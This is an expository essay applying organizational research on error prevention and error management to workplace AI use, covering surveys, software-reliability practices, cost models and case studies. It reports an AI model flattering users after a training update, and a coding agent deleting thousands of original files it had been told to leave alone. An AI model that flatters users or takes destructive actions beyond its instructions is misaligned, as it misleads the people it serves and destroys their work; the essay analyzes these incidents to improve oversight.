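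A firm's score is the average across the statements and across at least three of its managers. The 65 Dutch firms averaged 3.22 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the 47 German firms averaged 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.41. "High" means higher than other firms, so a Dutch firm one standard deviation above the mean can count as high with a score of about 3.5, only half a point above the middle of the scale.

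Error-aversion culture is measured with a separate set of 11 statements. Some are about feeling stressed, embarrassed or afraid, and others are about hiding errors, such as the view that people who admit errors are asking for trouble. Among the Dutch firms, the scores for error management and error aversion had a correlation of only −0.20, which was not statistically significant. A firm can therefore score high on both if its staff feel terrible about errors but still analyze them carefully. Van Dyck and colleagues suspect that strain and covering up may not belong in one measure, since people can also feel strain because they care about their work.

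In interviews with 16 managers, a retail manager described workers who had to stamp their work with a personal code but left it off so that nobody could trace a mistake. Another company printed three million letters whose addresses did not line up with the envelope windows. None of the errors directly concerned safety. Only one manager said that the organization had an explicit approach to errors, which was to prevent them. Silence about errors still seems common. Seckler, a management scholar at ESCP Business School, cites a 2023 survey in which 64% of German managers, and 82% of those in finance, rarely or never addressed errors.

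A firm could score high on this questionnaire even if its employees don't talk about AI errors. The statements are about what happens after people make a mistake, and a manager answering them may not think of a hallucination that somebody passed on. Anyone measuring this culture in AI work should probably add a statement such as "When people find a false claim in a model's output, they tell their colleagues".

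### The same strategy in software operations

Engineers who keep large websites running developed their own form of error management, apparently without drawing on Frese. Google's engineers describe it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). The book's introduction calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", in direct contrast to Philip Crosby's goal of zero defects. The engineers' approach rests on four practices.

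An error budget sets in advance how much failure is acceptable, which settles the argument between people who want to move quickly and people who want nothing to break. If a service handles 10 million requests a month and its managers set a target of 99.9% success, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 10,000 failed requests. Software counts the failures as they occur. Developers may release new features while some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, they stop most releases and work on reliability until the service meets its target again.

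In a staged release, engineers first give a new version to a small share of users and compare its failures with those of the old version. If the new version does no worse, they raise the share in steps until everybody has it. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and a faulty new version gets 5% of its answers wrong. That version would give 50,000 wrong answers a day if everyone had it, but only 500 if 1% of users did.

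Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. Engineers keep that version ready, and when the failure count jumps, they send users back to it before looking for the cause. This shortens the time an error does harm, because nobody has to understand the error before stopping it.

After a serious incident, the engineers review it without blaming anyone. They write down what happened and when, whom it affected, how they noticed, what contributed to it and what they will change, and they name a person responsible for each change. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information available at the time. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, they ask why one command could do that. *Site Reliability Engineering* traces these blameless reviews to aviation and health care, so operations engineers and organizational psychologists partly drew on the same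 sources.

All four practices depend on noticing failures, which is the main difficulty in applying them to hallucinations. An invented reference, unlike a server crash, leaves no record. Suppose the consulting firm wants to know whether a new model invents 6% of its references where the old one invented 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need to check roughly 1,900 references from each model. A small firm will not check that many by hand, but software that looks up titles could.

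Rollback also doesn't correct what the system has already produced. The firm can return to an older model if the developer still offers it, but the report already sent to the hospital stays there until somebody calls about it.

### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI used most of these practices in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI describes what happened in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

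Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

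The review looked for causes in the procedure and did not single out any employee. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics are good.

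Rollback ended the episode within days. The small trial did not help, because it mostly measured whether users liked the answers, and people like flattery. The most interesting part for the theory of error management is that the testers voiced their doubts and the company launched the update anyway. When people talk openly about errors, the errors get fixed sooner only if somebody is obliged to act on what they say.

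OpenAI's experience with sycophancy applies imperfectly to a firm that merely uses AI. Sycophancy is a general tendency, so millions of users could notice it within a weekend, but only one client may ever see a particular study that an AI invented. Also, the error in the psychologists' sense was OpenAI's decision to launch.

### The argument applied to AI work

For organizations that use AI, the argument has three premises: nobody can eliminate errors entirely, an error does more harm the longer it goes undetected, and talking openly about errors helps people detect them sooner. If all three hold, a firm should prevent the errors it can and make it normal to talk about the rest. Evidence can help test each premise, as well as the claim that firms learn from managing errors this way.

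| Claim | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can eliminate errors entirely | Is either strategy enough without the other? |
| Harm grows with the time to detection | Do people find AI errors before they do harm? |
| Open talk shortens that time | Do people report the errors they make with AI? Does tolerance make them careless, or punishment careful? |
| Open talk also produces learning | Do teams learn from a model's mistakes? |
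| The whole chain benefits the organization | Do firms with an error-management culture do better? |

The first premise is the safest, at least for now, even though error rates have fallen. It is also modest, because it does not specify how many errors will remain. A firm whose model made one minor error a year would hardly need a culture for dealing with errors.

Errors that spread, such as an invented study that a manager copies into a funding application, do more damage the longer they go undetected. This is less true at the extremes. A leaked patient file may do most of its damage in the first minute, and a wrong footnote may never do any, so a firm could reasonably spend little on preventing or finding such a footnote.

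The link between talking about errors and detecting them is the weakest when the errors come from AI. The theory was built for workplaces where somebody usually notices an error and then decides whether to mention it, but a hallucination may go unnoticed. Freedom from blame can lead the consultant to admit that she never opened the fifth reference, which tells her colleagues where to look, but it cannot lead her to report a falsehood that she still believes. The problem is worse when an agent works overnight with nobody reading its output, because the firm then needs records and automatic checks before it has anything to discuss.

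## The case for combining the two, and the doubt that either is enough

Van Dyck and colleagues call prevention the first line of defense and error management the second, for errors that prevention misses, so firms don't have to choose between them. They think most firms already practice prevention, often without having thought much about it, but few deliberately develop error management.

Managers sometimes object that a company cannot risk selling faulty products. Van Dyck and colleagues agree, but they point out that a faulty product is a consequence of an error, and may mean that prevention failed and nobody managed the error either. They expect error management to matter most for firms with complex products in a turbulent environment, and less where production is standardized, but they did not test this. If they are right, firms that rely on AI should need error management more than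 most, because developers replace the models several times a year.

Combining error prevention with error management is difficult. Ivey Business Journal's *Mistakes Happen* calls this a paradox because prevention typically treats every error as unacceptable, while error management starts by accepting errors. An employee who hears both messages from the same manager may wonder which one applies to her. A firm can ease the tension by being strict about the work and lenient with the person. For example, it can refuse to send out an unchecked reference list and still thank whoever reports a false entry.

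### Cockpits and control rooms

Airlines have combined the strategies for decades under the name "threat and error management". The psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas developed it in the 1990s, largely by watching crews at work. A threat comes from outside the crew, such as a storm or a wrong instruction from a controller. An error is the crew's own deviation from what they or the airline intended. If the crew handle either badly, the plane may end up in an "undesired state" short of an accident, such as flying too low or too fast. Crews learn to avoid errors, catch the ones they make and limit the effects of any they don't catch in time.

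This fits AI work well. The invented study is a threat to the consultant, pasting it into the report is her error, and the report in the hospital's files is the undesired state. Pilots discuss likely threats before a flight, and she could likewise note beforehand which parts of the job the model tends to get wrong. The comparison is weaker for noticing threats, because pilots can see a storm on radar, while the consultant has no similar instrument to show her a hallucination.

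Research on "high-reliability organizations" reached similar conclusions. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grids avoid accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized the findings as five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies them to AI. These organizations study near misses and take a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and hire people who will see the same event differently. A small group always keeps track of what the system is doing. Teams practice improvising so they can cope with surprises. Anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations.

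Weick and Sutcliffe later grouped the first three habits as anticipation and the other two as containment, which roughly matches prevention and management. But the researchers chose to study organizations that had avoided accidents. Without similar organizations that had accidents for comparison, it is hard to know which habits made the difference. A small consulting firm also usually can't spare people to watch for trouble, as an aircraft carrier can.

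Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but 2,451 other alarms, about 91% of the total, were false. Officers who can check each alarm calmly might manage that error rate. Even at the same rate, an officer whose body camera raises a false alarm during a confrontation with someone who may be armed has no time to catch the error.

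### An oil company that fixed things later

The two strategies can also interfere with each other. Van der Byl and Vredenburg (2023), in *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management*, studied Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil company that received a record $675,000 fine in 2009 for two environmental offenses. The court also required Suncor to fund and take part in research. Employees could speak frankly because the legal case was over. The study draws on 71 interviews, 50 of them inside the company.

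Suncor applied for permission to build Firebag, a plant that uses steam to loosen heavy oil underground. The application promised a vapor recovery unit, which captures gas that would otherwise escape from a tank. The engineers dropped the unit from the design, partly because a pilot plant elsewhere had not needed one. They asked the approvals staff to remove a related item, the gas blankets on the tanks, but the staff did not know that the two worked together and left the recovery unit in the application. Nobody compared the final application with the design. When the regulator's approval arrived, somebody filed it and forgot about it. Suncor reported the missing unit in July 2006, more than two and a half years after commercial production began.

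Van der Byl and Vredenburg blame a culture of moving fast and fixing problems later. One interviewee described the company as "very good at putting out fires and not so good at preventing them." That approach had worked in Suncor's long-established mining business, where procedures were settled and the risk of serious error was small. At Firebag, staff reused procedures from mining and the pilot that did not fit the new technology. The researchers conclude that emphasizing either error management or error prevention can weaken the other.

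Suncor may not have had an error-management culture at all. Van Dyck and colleagues' questionnaire covers detecting errors quickly, analyzing them and telling colleagues, and Suncor did badly at all of these. Van der Byl and Vredenburg did not measure the culture with a questionnaire, and they turned to the research on errors only while analyzing their interviews. They acknowledge that they studied a single case and that people were recalling events up to a decade old. High oil prices also encouraged haste, and Suncor noted in its own analysis that people on the project wanted to save money. The study is therefore better evidence against "we'll fix it later" than against error management as psychologists define it.

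The finding about old procedures applies well to AI. The consulting firm's style check was probably good enough when its consultants had read every study they cited. Now that a model does the searching, the same check lets an invented study through, and a firm used to fixing errors when clients complain may not think of replacing the check.

### Accidents that get past both

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in certain systems, however well they are run. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresees, and the systems are "tightly coupled", so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

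The consultant's report has neither of these properties, since days pass between steps and anyone can stop to look. A chain of AI agents that act on one another's results within seconds could easily have both. Perrow's argument is a reason to build pauses into such a chain, even though they slow the work, and to keep agents out of some tasks. His argument is hard to test, though, because someone who believes it can attribute a long record without accidents to luck.

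Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on this tradition in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that a good AUC, a common score for model performance, does not make the whole system safe. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But the version in the 737 MAX differed in ways that pilots had not heard about, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

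Kroll and colleagues are also wary of treating culture as a remedy. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn that engineers think of culture as something to install, like an operating system. A firm can appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't genuine. Genuine dissent can also fail, as it did when managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in the cold despite engineers' repeated warnings. Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether an organization has agreed beforehand that a particular concern will be decisive. An error budget is an agreement of this kind. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were free to voice them but had no such agreement to rely on.

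Their evidence is a set of cases chosen because they ended in disaster. Many other organizations presumably rush their work and ignore bad news without a catastrophe, so the cases don't show how much these habits raise a firm's risk. But the advice to decide in advance what will stop a launch takes little effort to follow and does not depend on the size of that risk.

The engineer Nancy Leveson recommends removing hazards from the design instead of making each component more reliable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI. Designers first identify the states that a system should never enter, then build in constraints that prevent them. For the consulting firm, one such state is a finished report with a reference that nobody has matched to a real publication. The firm could set its software to block the export of such a report. This works without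 making the model more accurate or requiring a special culture, but only for hazards that somebody has thought of and that software can detect.

### What errors cost

A simple model makes it easier to compare the strategies. Suppose a firm uses N outputs from an AI model, and a share p of them contain an error. People or software catch a share d of the errors before they do harm, and repairing each of these costs r. Each error they miss costs h. Then:

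expected loss = N × p × [d × r + (1 − d) × h]

In a purely illustrative case, a firm's AI produces 10,000 outputs, and 2% of them contain errors. The firm detects 80% of these 200 errors and repairs those 160 for $50 each, or $8,000. The other 40 cause $5,000 of harm each, or $200,000, which brings the total cost to $208,000.

| Illustrative case | Error rate (p) | Detection (d) | Errors missed | Expected loss |
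|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | 40 | $208,000 |
| Fewer errors | 1% | 80% | 20 | $104,000 |
| Better detection | 2% | 90% | 20 | $109,000 |
| Both | 1% | 90% | 10 | $54,500 |
| Fewer errors, lax checkers | 1% | 60% | 40 | $203,000 |

Nearly all the loss comes from missed errors, so halving the error rate is worth about as much as raising detection to 90%. People often become lax when errors are rare, and if the checkers do, the firm can lose almost everything it gained from a better model. If detection fell below about 59%, the firm would be worse off than at the start. Even alert checkers may catch a smaller share of errors if the better model has stopped making the obvious ones, leaving only subtle ones.

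The table leaves out what the measures cost. Reducing errors may require a more expensive model or a search tool, and staff have to answer any additional questions the model declines. Better detection requires somebody to check all 10,000 outputs, not only the 200 with errors. It saves $99,000 in this example, or $9.90 per output. If a checker costs $60 an hour, the additional checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about ten minutes per output.

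The savings from the two measures also overlap, because a prevented error no longer needs to be detected. Once the firm has halved its error rate, raising detection to 90% saves another $49,500, half of what it would have saved at the original error rate. A firm can agree that both strategies are useful and still sensibly decide that adding the second isn't worth the cost.

The model's main weakness is that it uses an average for h. Leveson objects to reducing safety to a single probability, partly because doing so hides the differences between dangers. One leaked patient file could do more harm than a thousand wrong footnotes, so a firm should do the calculation separately for each kind of error.

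### When each strategy pays

Reversibility determines how much a firm gains by catching an error. If repairing an error costs as much as the harm, then r = h and the formula reduces to N × p × h. Detection no longer matters, and the firm can reduce its loss only by making fewer errors, giving the AI fewer risky tasks or reducing the harm each error does. The same is true if the harm is complete as soon as the AI acts, because any later check comes too late and d is zero, although requiring approval before the action would still help. When an error is in a draft that anyone can correct, catching it avoids almost all of the harm.

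The easier an error is to detect, the less it costs to raise d. Software can find dead links at almost no cost, so a firm can tolerate a model that produces many of them. A person may need half an hour to discover that a real study does not support the claim that cites it. For errors like that, the firm might do better to pay for a more accurate model or to stop asking the model for such claims.

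Measures with a fixed cost make more sense at high volume. In the example, halving the error rate saves $10.40 per output, so a tool that does this for a flat $50,000 pays for itself after about 4,800 outputs. Human checking costs roughly the same per output at any volume. A firm that writes a dozen reports a year should probably have someone open every reference. A company that answers a million customer questions can't check them all by hand, so it needs a better model and automatic checks.

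### What people can undo after an agent acts

Judging whether an error is reversible is harder when an AI agent has acted on its own. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. For example, deleting a conversation does not recall an e-mail the agent sent during it.

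*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Backups meet the first condition, but they can't meet the third once an outsider has read a confidential file.

Undoing an action can cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a copy saved before the agent's edit, they erased the changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved those changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit. If the edits overlapped, the program left them for a person to resolve.

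Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read information to those that nobody can undo, such as disclosing information to outsiders. Their draft list of 536 tools puts 333 in the safest class and 115 in the least reversible one. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, so the same tool may be safer in one firm than in another.

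Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models. Claude judged 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, to be irreversible, and 80% of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is relatively easy, so the irreversible share may rise as agents take on other work.

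Lost files can in principle be recovered, but a developer's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how that can fail. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told the agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent followed the pointers and, in less than two minutes, deleted 48,218 working files along with about 7,300 it was supposed to delete.

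The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. Its index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names. But the agent had also deleted the stored contents and the history, so Git could not restore the files. Only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions seems to have failed, since the files were his own and there was no sign that an outsider had seen anything. With a full copy that the agent couldn't reach, he could have restored everything.

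The agent told him at once that it had broken something, but without such a copy he couldn't restore the files. Prevention had also failed, because the agent had been told to leave the originals alone but mistook them for copies. Removing its permission to delete the originals would have helped. The story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

### An acne pilot in Utah

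Utah is deliberately combining the two strategies in a pilot. The state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne under physicians' oversight, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the pilot works.

The preventive part restricts what the system can do. The system uses photos of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It offers drugs applied to the skin but no pills, and it does not treat severe acne. These limits probably reduce the error rate. They probably also reduce the harm per error, since the wrong cream usually does less damage than the wrong pill.

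Physicians' reviews are the second safeguard, and they become less strict in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

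Only the first stage lets a physician stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. A daily review may still come early enough, because someone who has used the wrong cream for a day can usually stop. The weekly sample mainly measures how often the system errs and will miss most individual errors. Moving through these stages reduces detection on purpose as evidence about the error rate accumulates, rather than because checkers gradually stop paying attention.

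The first stage can't provide much of that evidence. If physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical standard. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for acne creams but alarming for heart drugs.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but disagreement doesn't always mean the system was wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives early results for another company's system, which renews prescriptions. The first physician agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. In 97% of cases, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. So the second physician would have approved about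 two thirds of the renewals that the first would not. The sample was small, but an error rate based on a single reviewer's judgments may partly reflect that reviewer's caution.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the acne pilot also needs federal approval, since Utah can waive only its own rules. A firm can copy the three stages for less regulated work without settling that question. It should decide before it starts which findings would send the system back to full review, because by the third stage it will be used to the savings.

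## Do organizations with an error-management culture do better?

The best-known evidence that error management improves firms' results comes from two surveys by van Dyck and colleagues, who compared firms' scores on the culture questionnaire with their results. Firms with higher scores did better in both the Netherlands and Germany. But it is hard to tell from a survey whether the culture improved the results or good results made managers more relaxed about errors. Researchers later ran experiments to find out, but their findings conflict.

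### Dutch and German firms

For the Dutch survey, van Dyck and colleagues approached 300 firms with 100 to 500 employees, from banks to construction companies. They avoided large companies because those are less likely to have a single culture. At least three managers completed the questionnaire at 65 firms (22%), and 350 managers took part in total.

The researchers measured performance in two ways. Managers judged how far their firm had achieved its most important goal in the past year and how successful it was compared with similar firms. A Dutch consultancy rated firms' "survivability" from 1 to 5 by how closely their finances resembled those of businesses that had become insolvent. This rating did not depend on the managers' opinions, but it existed for only 25 of the 65 firms, and the consultancy keeps its exact formula secret.

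In Germany, 165 managers from 47 of 269 firms (17%) took part. For these firms, the researchers could look up return on assets, which compares a year's profit with the capital invested in the firm, for 1997 and 1998. They could therefore check whether firms with a stronger error-management culture did better in 1998 than expected from their 1997 profits.

The table gives the standardized coefficients (β). A β of 0.42 means that a firm whose culture score is one standard deviation higher tends to do 0.42 standard deviations better on the outcome, after allowing for factors such as size and industry.

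| Outcome | Firms | β for error-management culture | β for error-aversion culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement, Netherlands | 65 | 0.42 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Survivability, Netherlands | 25 | 0.51 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Goal achievement, Germany | 47 | 0.58 | – |
| Return on assets in 1998, Germany | 47 | 0.27 | – |

The German survey left out error aversion. In the Dutch survey, error aversion had no significant relation to performance. Both coefficients were positive, whereas one would expect negative ones if fear and concealment did serious damage. The samples are too small to conclude that hiding errors is harmless, particularly as the measure also covers people who merely feel bad about their errors.

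The survivability result is the least certain of the four. The simple correlation between error-management culture and survivability was 0.46, but with only 25 firms, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.72. In a sample that small, only correlations above roughly 0.40 are statistically significant, so a study of this size will usually overestimate any modest effect it detects. Adding the two culture scores to the firm's age, size and industry did not significantly improve the prediction of survivability by the usual standard.

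The results for goal achievement come from more firms, but the same managers rated both their firm's culture and its success. A manager who is proud of the firm may rate both highly. In Germany, the link between culture and managers' ratings of success was about twice as strong as the link between culture and the firms' financial accounts.

Return on assets is therefore the best evidence in the two surveys, though the timing of the questionnaire weakens it. Managers received it in the fall of 1998, when most of the year was over, and many of them probably knew how the firm was doing. Controlling for 1997 profits does not remove the influence of good news during 1998. The culture scores also correlated almost as strongly with profits in 1997 (0.26, just short of significance) as with profits in 1998 (0.32). This could be because the culture had existed for years, or because managers find it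 easier to be open about errors after a good year.

The low response rates are probably a smaller problem. The German firms that took part did not differ significantly from the others in profit, size or industry. Firms that dislike talking about errors may well have ignored the survey, but comparing only fairly open firms would be more likely to hide a link between error culture and performance than to create one.

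The questionnaire seems to reflect what people do, if only loosely. The researchers rated their interviews with 16 managers for error management, and these ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.40, which was not quite significant. Managers who described more error management also described less blame and more empathy. One of them explained that if people are afraid, they become less open and the firm discovers its errors later.

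The link with performance appeared in surveys in two countries and with two financial measures that have little in common, so it is less likely to be due to chance. It could still have a hidden common cause, because a capable management team might produce both open discussion of errors and good profits in any country.

### The estimated gain in profit

Van Dyck and colleagues use the German data to estimate what a firm could gain by raising its culture score by one standard deviation. A manufacturer's return on assets would rise from 7.7% to 10%, and other firms' from 9.9% to 12.2%. They estimate that profitability would increase by about 19% to 23%, or about $200,000 for a company that earns $1 million.

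The percentages are too low. The gain is 2.3 percentage points in both cases, and the researchers evidently divided it by the final figure instead of the starting one. Dividing by the starting figure gives about 30% for manufacturers (2.3/7.7) and about 23% for the others (2.3/9.9). The company with $1 million would gain $230,000 to $300,000.

The corrected estimate of 2.3 percentage points is larger than the uncorrected one but no more reliable. The paper's test statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 4.5 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Culture accounted for only about 6% of the differences in return on assets between the firms.

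The estimate also assumes that culture causes profit and that a program can raise the culture score by one standard deviation, or 0.41 points on the five-point scale. The second assumption is based on the typical results of management training, because nobody in either survey tried to change a firm's culture. A consulting firm can't rely on the 23% or 30% figure to judge whether such a program would pay for itself.

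### Hospitals and innovation

In *An investigation of the relationship between safety climate and medication errors*, Hofmann and Mark (2006) studied a random national sample of hospitals, where errors are more serious. Their questionnaire combined nine questions about safety in general with 13 from the Error Orientation Questionnaire, which van Dyck and colleagues also used to develop theirs. Units with better scores had fewer medication errors, urinary tract infections and back injuries among nurses, and their patients and nurses were more satisfied.

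Counts of medication errors can be misleading, because a unit that talks openly about errors may record more of them, as Amy Edmondson found in an earlier hospital study. Hofmann and Mark counted only errors that caused some harm, which are probably harder to leave out of the records. Data on infections and patients' opinions depend even less on whether nurses admit mistakes, so those results are more convincing.

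The questionnaire covered both whether people followed safety procedures and whether they responded constructively to errors, so the results can't be attributed to error management alone. The study is better evidence for combining prevention and management than for either one alone.

The link with medication errors and back injuries was stronger on units whose patients had more complex conditions. This fits what van Dyck and colleagues expected of complex work. By this reasoning, a firm whose consultants use AI to weigh conflicting studies on heart patients should gain more from an open culture than one whose clerks use it to format addresses, because the consultants' work is harder to standardize.

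In *The role of error management culture for firm and individual innovativeness*, Fischer, Frese and colleagues extended the argument to new products and ideas. They expected firms that handle errors well to innovate more, because anything new is prone to error. Klamar and colleagues list the study among those that found a benefit. The link is plausible, but, as with profit, the influence could also run the other way, because a firm that tries many new things gets plenty of practice in dealing with errors.

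Pooling many studies would help with small samples but wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Keith and Frese's meta-analysis pools training experiments, which measure how well individuals learn a skill rather than how well firms perform.

Michael Frese, who did much to develop the theory, is an author of both company surveys and the innovation study, and took part in the team experiments. This is common in a small field, and he and his colleagues have published results that went against their predictions. Still, the evidence for the theory would be stronger if more of the tests came from people with no stake in it.

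### Experiments with newly formed teams

In Horvath's experiment with 60 student teams of three, researchers chose at random which teams received an error-management culture, so good results could not have produced the culture. Each team had ten minutes to build the tallest tower it could from dry spaghetti, with a marshmallow on top, and another ten to build a track that kept a marble rolling for as long as possible.

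Twenty teams read that they should keep testing their structure, be glad when it collapsed and discuss what had gone wrong. Another 20 read that the most successful teams had made the most errors and talked about them openly. The last 20 read that they should work carefully, because errors waste time and cause stress. Every team then wrote its own rules for dealing with errors on a flipchart, which stayed in the room.

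The 40 teams given the error-management instructions rated their culture higher than the other 20 did (β = 0.36) and performed better (β = 0.29). The performance gap was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a few minutes of reading and discussion. The two versions of the instructions worked about equally well. After controlling for the culture ratings, the remaining effect of the instructions was small and not significant, as one would expect if they worked by changing the culture.

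One reason to be careful with this result is that no group worked without instructions about errors, so the encouragement may have helped the 40 teams or the warning may have held back the other 20. Researchers in this field argue that people try to avoid errors anyway, which would make the warning fairly harmless, but the experiment did not test this.

Some of the benefit may have come from early testing rather than from the culture, because the instructions also contained good advice about building towers. A team that tests its tower early will find out that the marshmallow is heavier than it looks, regardless of how its members feel about errors.

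Finally, the teams rated their culture after the task, so a team that built a tall tower may have remembered its discussions more favorably.

The two experiments by Klamar and colleagues, by contrast, showed no direct effect on performance. In the survival experiment, student teams ranked 15 pieces of equipment for use on the moon, and then for survival at sea. The instructions considerably raised the teams' ratings for error-management culture. But teams with higher ratings did not come significantly closer to the experts' rankings, with coefficients of −0.18 for the moon and 0.11 for the sea.

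For the marketing plans, the coefficients were 0.17 for the quality of the ideas and 0.15 for their number, and again neither was statistically significant. A small benefit is quite possible, but these links are much weaker than the strong ones in the company surveys.

In the marketing experiment, Klamar and colleagues also had some teams read the same encouragement to make errors and learn from them, but not write down any principles. Their culture ratings were the same as under the instructions to avoid errors. An e-mail announcing a new attitude to AI errors may therefore not be enough to change a team's culture.

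### Why a collapsing tower may matter

The difference between the two sets of results may come from how quickly people could see their errors. When a spaghetti tower falls over, the team can see that something went wrong and usually has time to try again. In the survival tasks, a team that wrongly considered matches useful on the moon got no such signal. The students saw the experts' ranking only after handing in their own, when they could no longer correct it. Klamar and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have realized at once that they had made an error, or what it was.

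This explanation fits the theory, but it is a guess made after the results were known. The tasks differed in other ways too, and neither set of experiments compared quick feedback with slow feedback on the same task.

If the guess is right, these results are harder to apply to AI. When the consultant pastes an invented study into her report, nothing immediately shows her the mistake. Her task is more like ranking equipment for the moon, except that she may never see the experts' answer. An encouraging instruction would then do little by itself. The firm would first have to make the error visible, for example with software that looks up every cited title while she is still writing.

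Some AI work gives quick feedback. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a program that crashes is much like a tower that collapses. The tower experiment is a better guide to that kind of work than to research reports, although code can also run without crashing and give wrong answers.

### A right to error at a French insurer

In the experiments, strangers took on a new culture within minutes, at least nominally. Cusin and Goujon-Belghit studied a much slower attempt to change the culture at MAIF, the French insurer that gave its staff a "right to error". They interviewed 28 of the company's nearly 7,000 employees, mostly in early 2017, and read internal documents and surveys.

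Primary school teachers founded MAIF in 1934, and its staff took pride in flawless work. One director recalled that everyone was afraid of making a mistake, even though the company hardly ever punished anyone for it. This fits poorly with the idea that people hide errors mainly because they expect punishment. Several employees traced the fear to French schools.

MAIF's right to error started in 2012 as a promise to claims handlers who had become salespeople in a reorganization. The company would not start incompetence proceedings against them for missing sales targets in their first two years. By 2015 the right was part of the strategic plan, and its purpose had shifted toward encouraging people to experiment. MAIF trained managers to give constructive feedback, offered them coaching, and created a ten-person group to support the change.

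Attitudes changed slowly. An outside institute asked employees whether their managers accepted honest mistakes, and the score rose by 6 points between 2015 and 2017. Even then, only about two thirds of employees saw the company as tolerant of errors. Without a similar company for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the policy.

Employees became more willing to tell their managers about mistakes, but many still did not want to tell their coworkers, and they disliked the suggestion that they should celebrate errors. This interrupts the process that van Dyck and colleagues describe, in which people learn from one another's mistakes. If the consultant tells only her manager about the invented study, her coworkers remain just as likely to trust the model unless the manager warns them.

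Management and staff also meant different things by "errors". The company's leaders talked about failed experiments, while the people who dealt with customers thought of slips, such as paying a claim the company should have refused. A call center manager wanted the leaders to say outright that nobody would get in trouble for a wrong payment. Employees found failed experiments fairly easy to accept and slips much harder, although slips were far more common.

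This casts some doubt on surveys that ask only managers. Van Dyck and colleagues concede that ordinary employees might see their firm's culture differently from managers. At MAIF, a senior manager thinking of failed experiments could honestly have given the company a high score, while a claims handler who had just made a wrong payment would have given it a lower one.

Firms that introduce AI could easily repeat the misunderstanding. Managers often tell staff to experiment with the new tools, and they may sincerely accept failed experiments. But pasting in a reference without opening it looks like carelessness rather than an experiment, so the consultant may not feel the permission covers her. It would help if the firm named this error when it told staff what they could safely admit.

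MAIF had advantages that many firms lack. It pays by seniority and without commissions, staff turnover is very low, and employees identify strongly with the company. Cusin and Goujon-Belghit think this commitment kept tolerance of mistakes from turning into carelessness. Even so, some managers who were used to close control felt lost under the new policy, and some employees worried when the company's leaders admitted their own mistakes.

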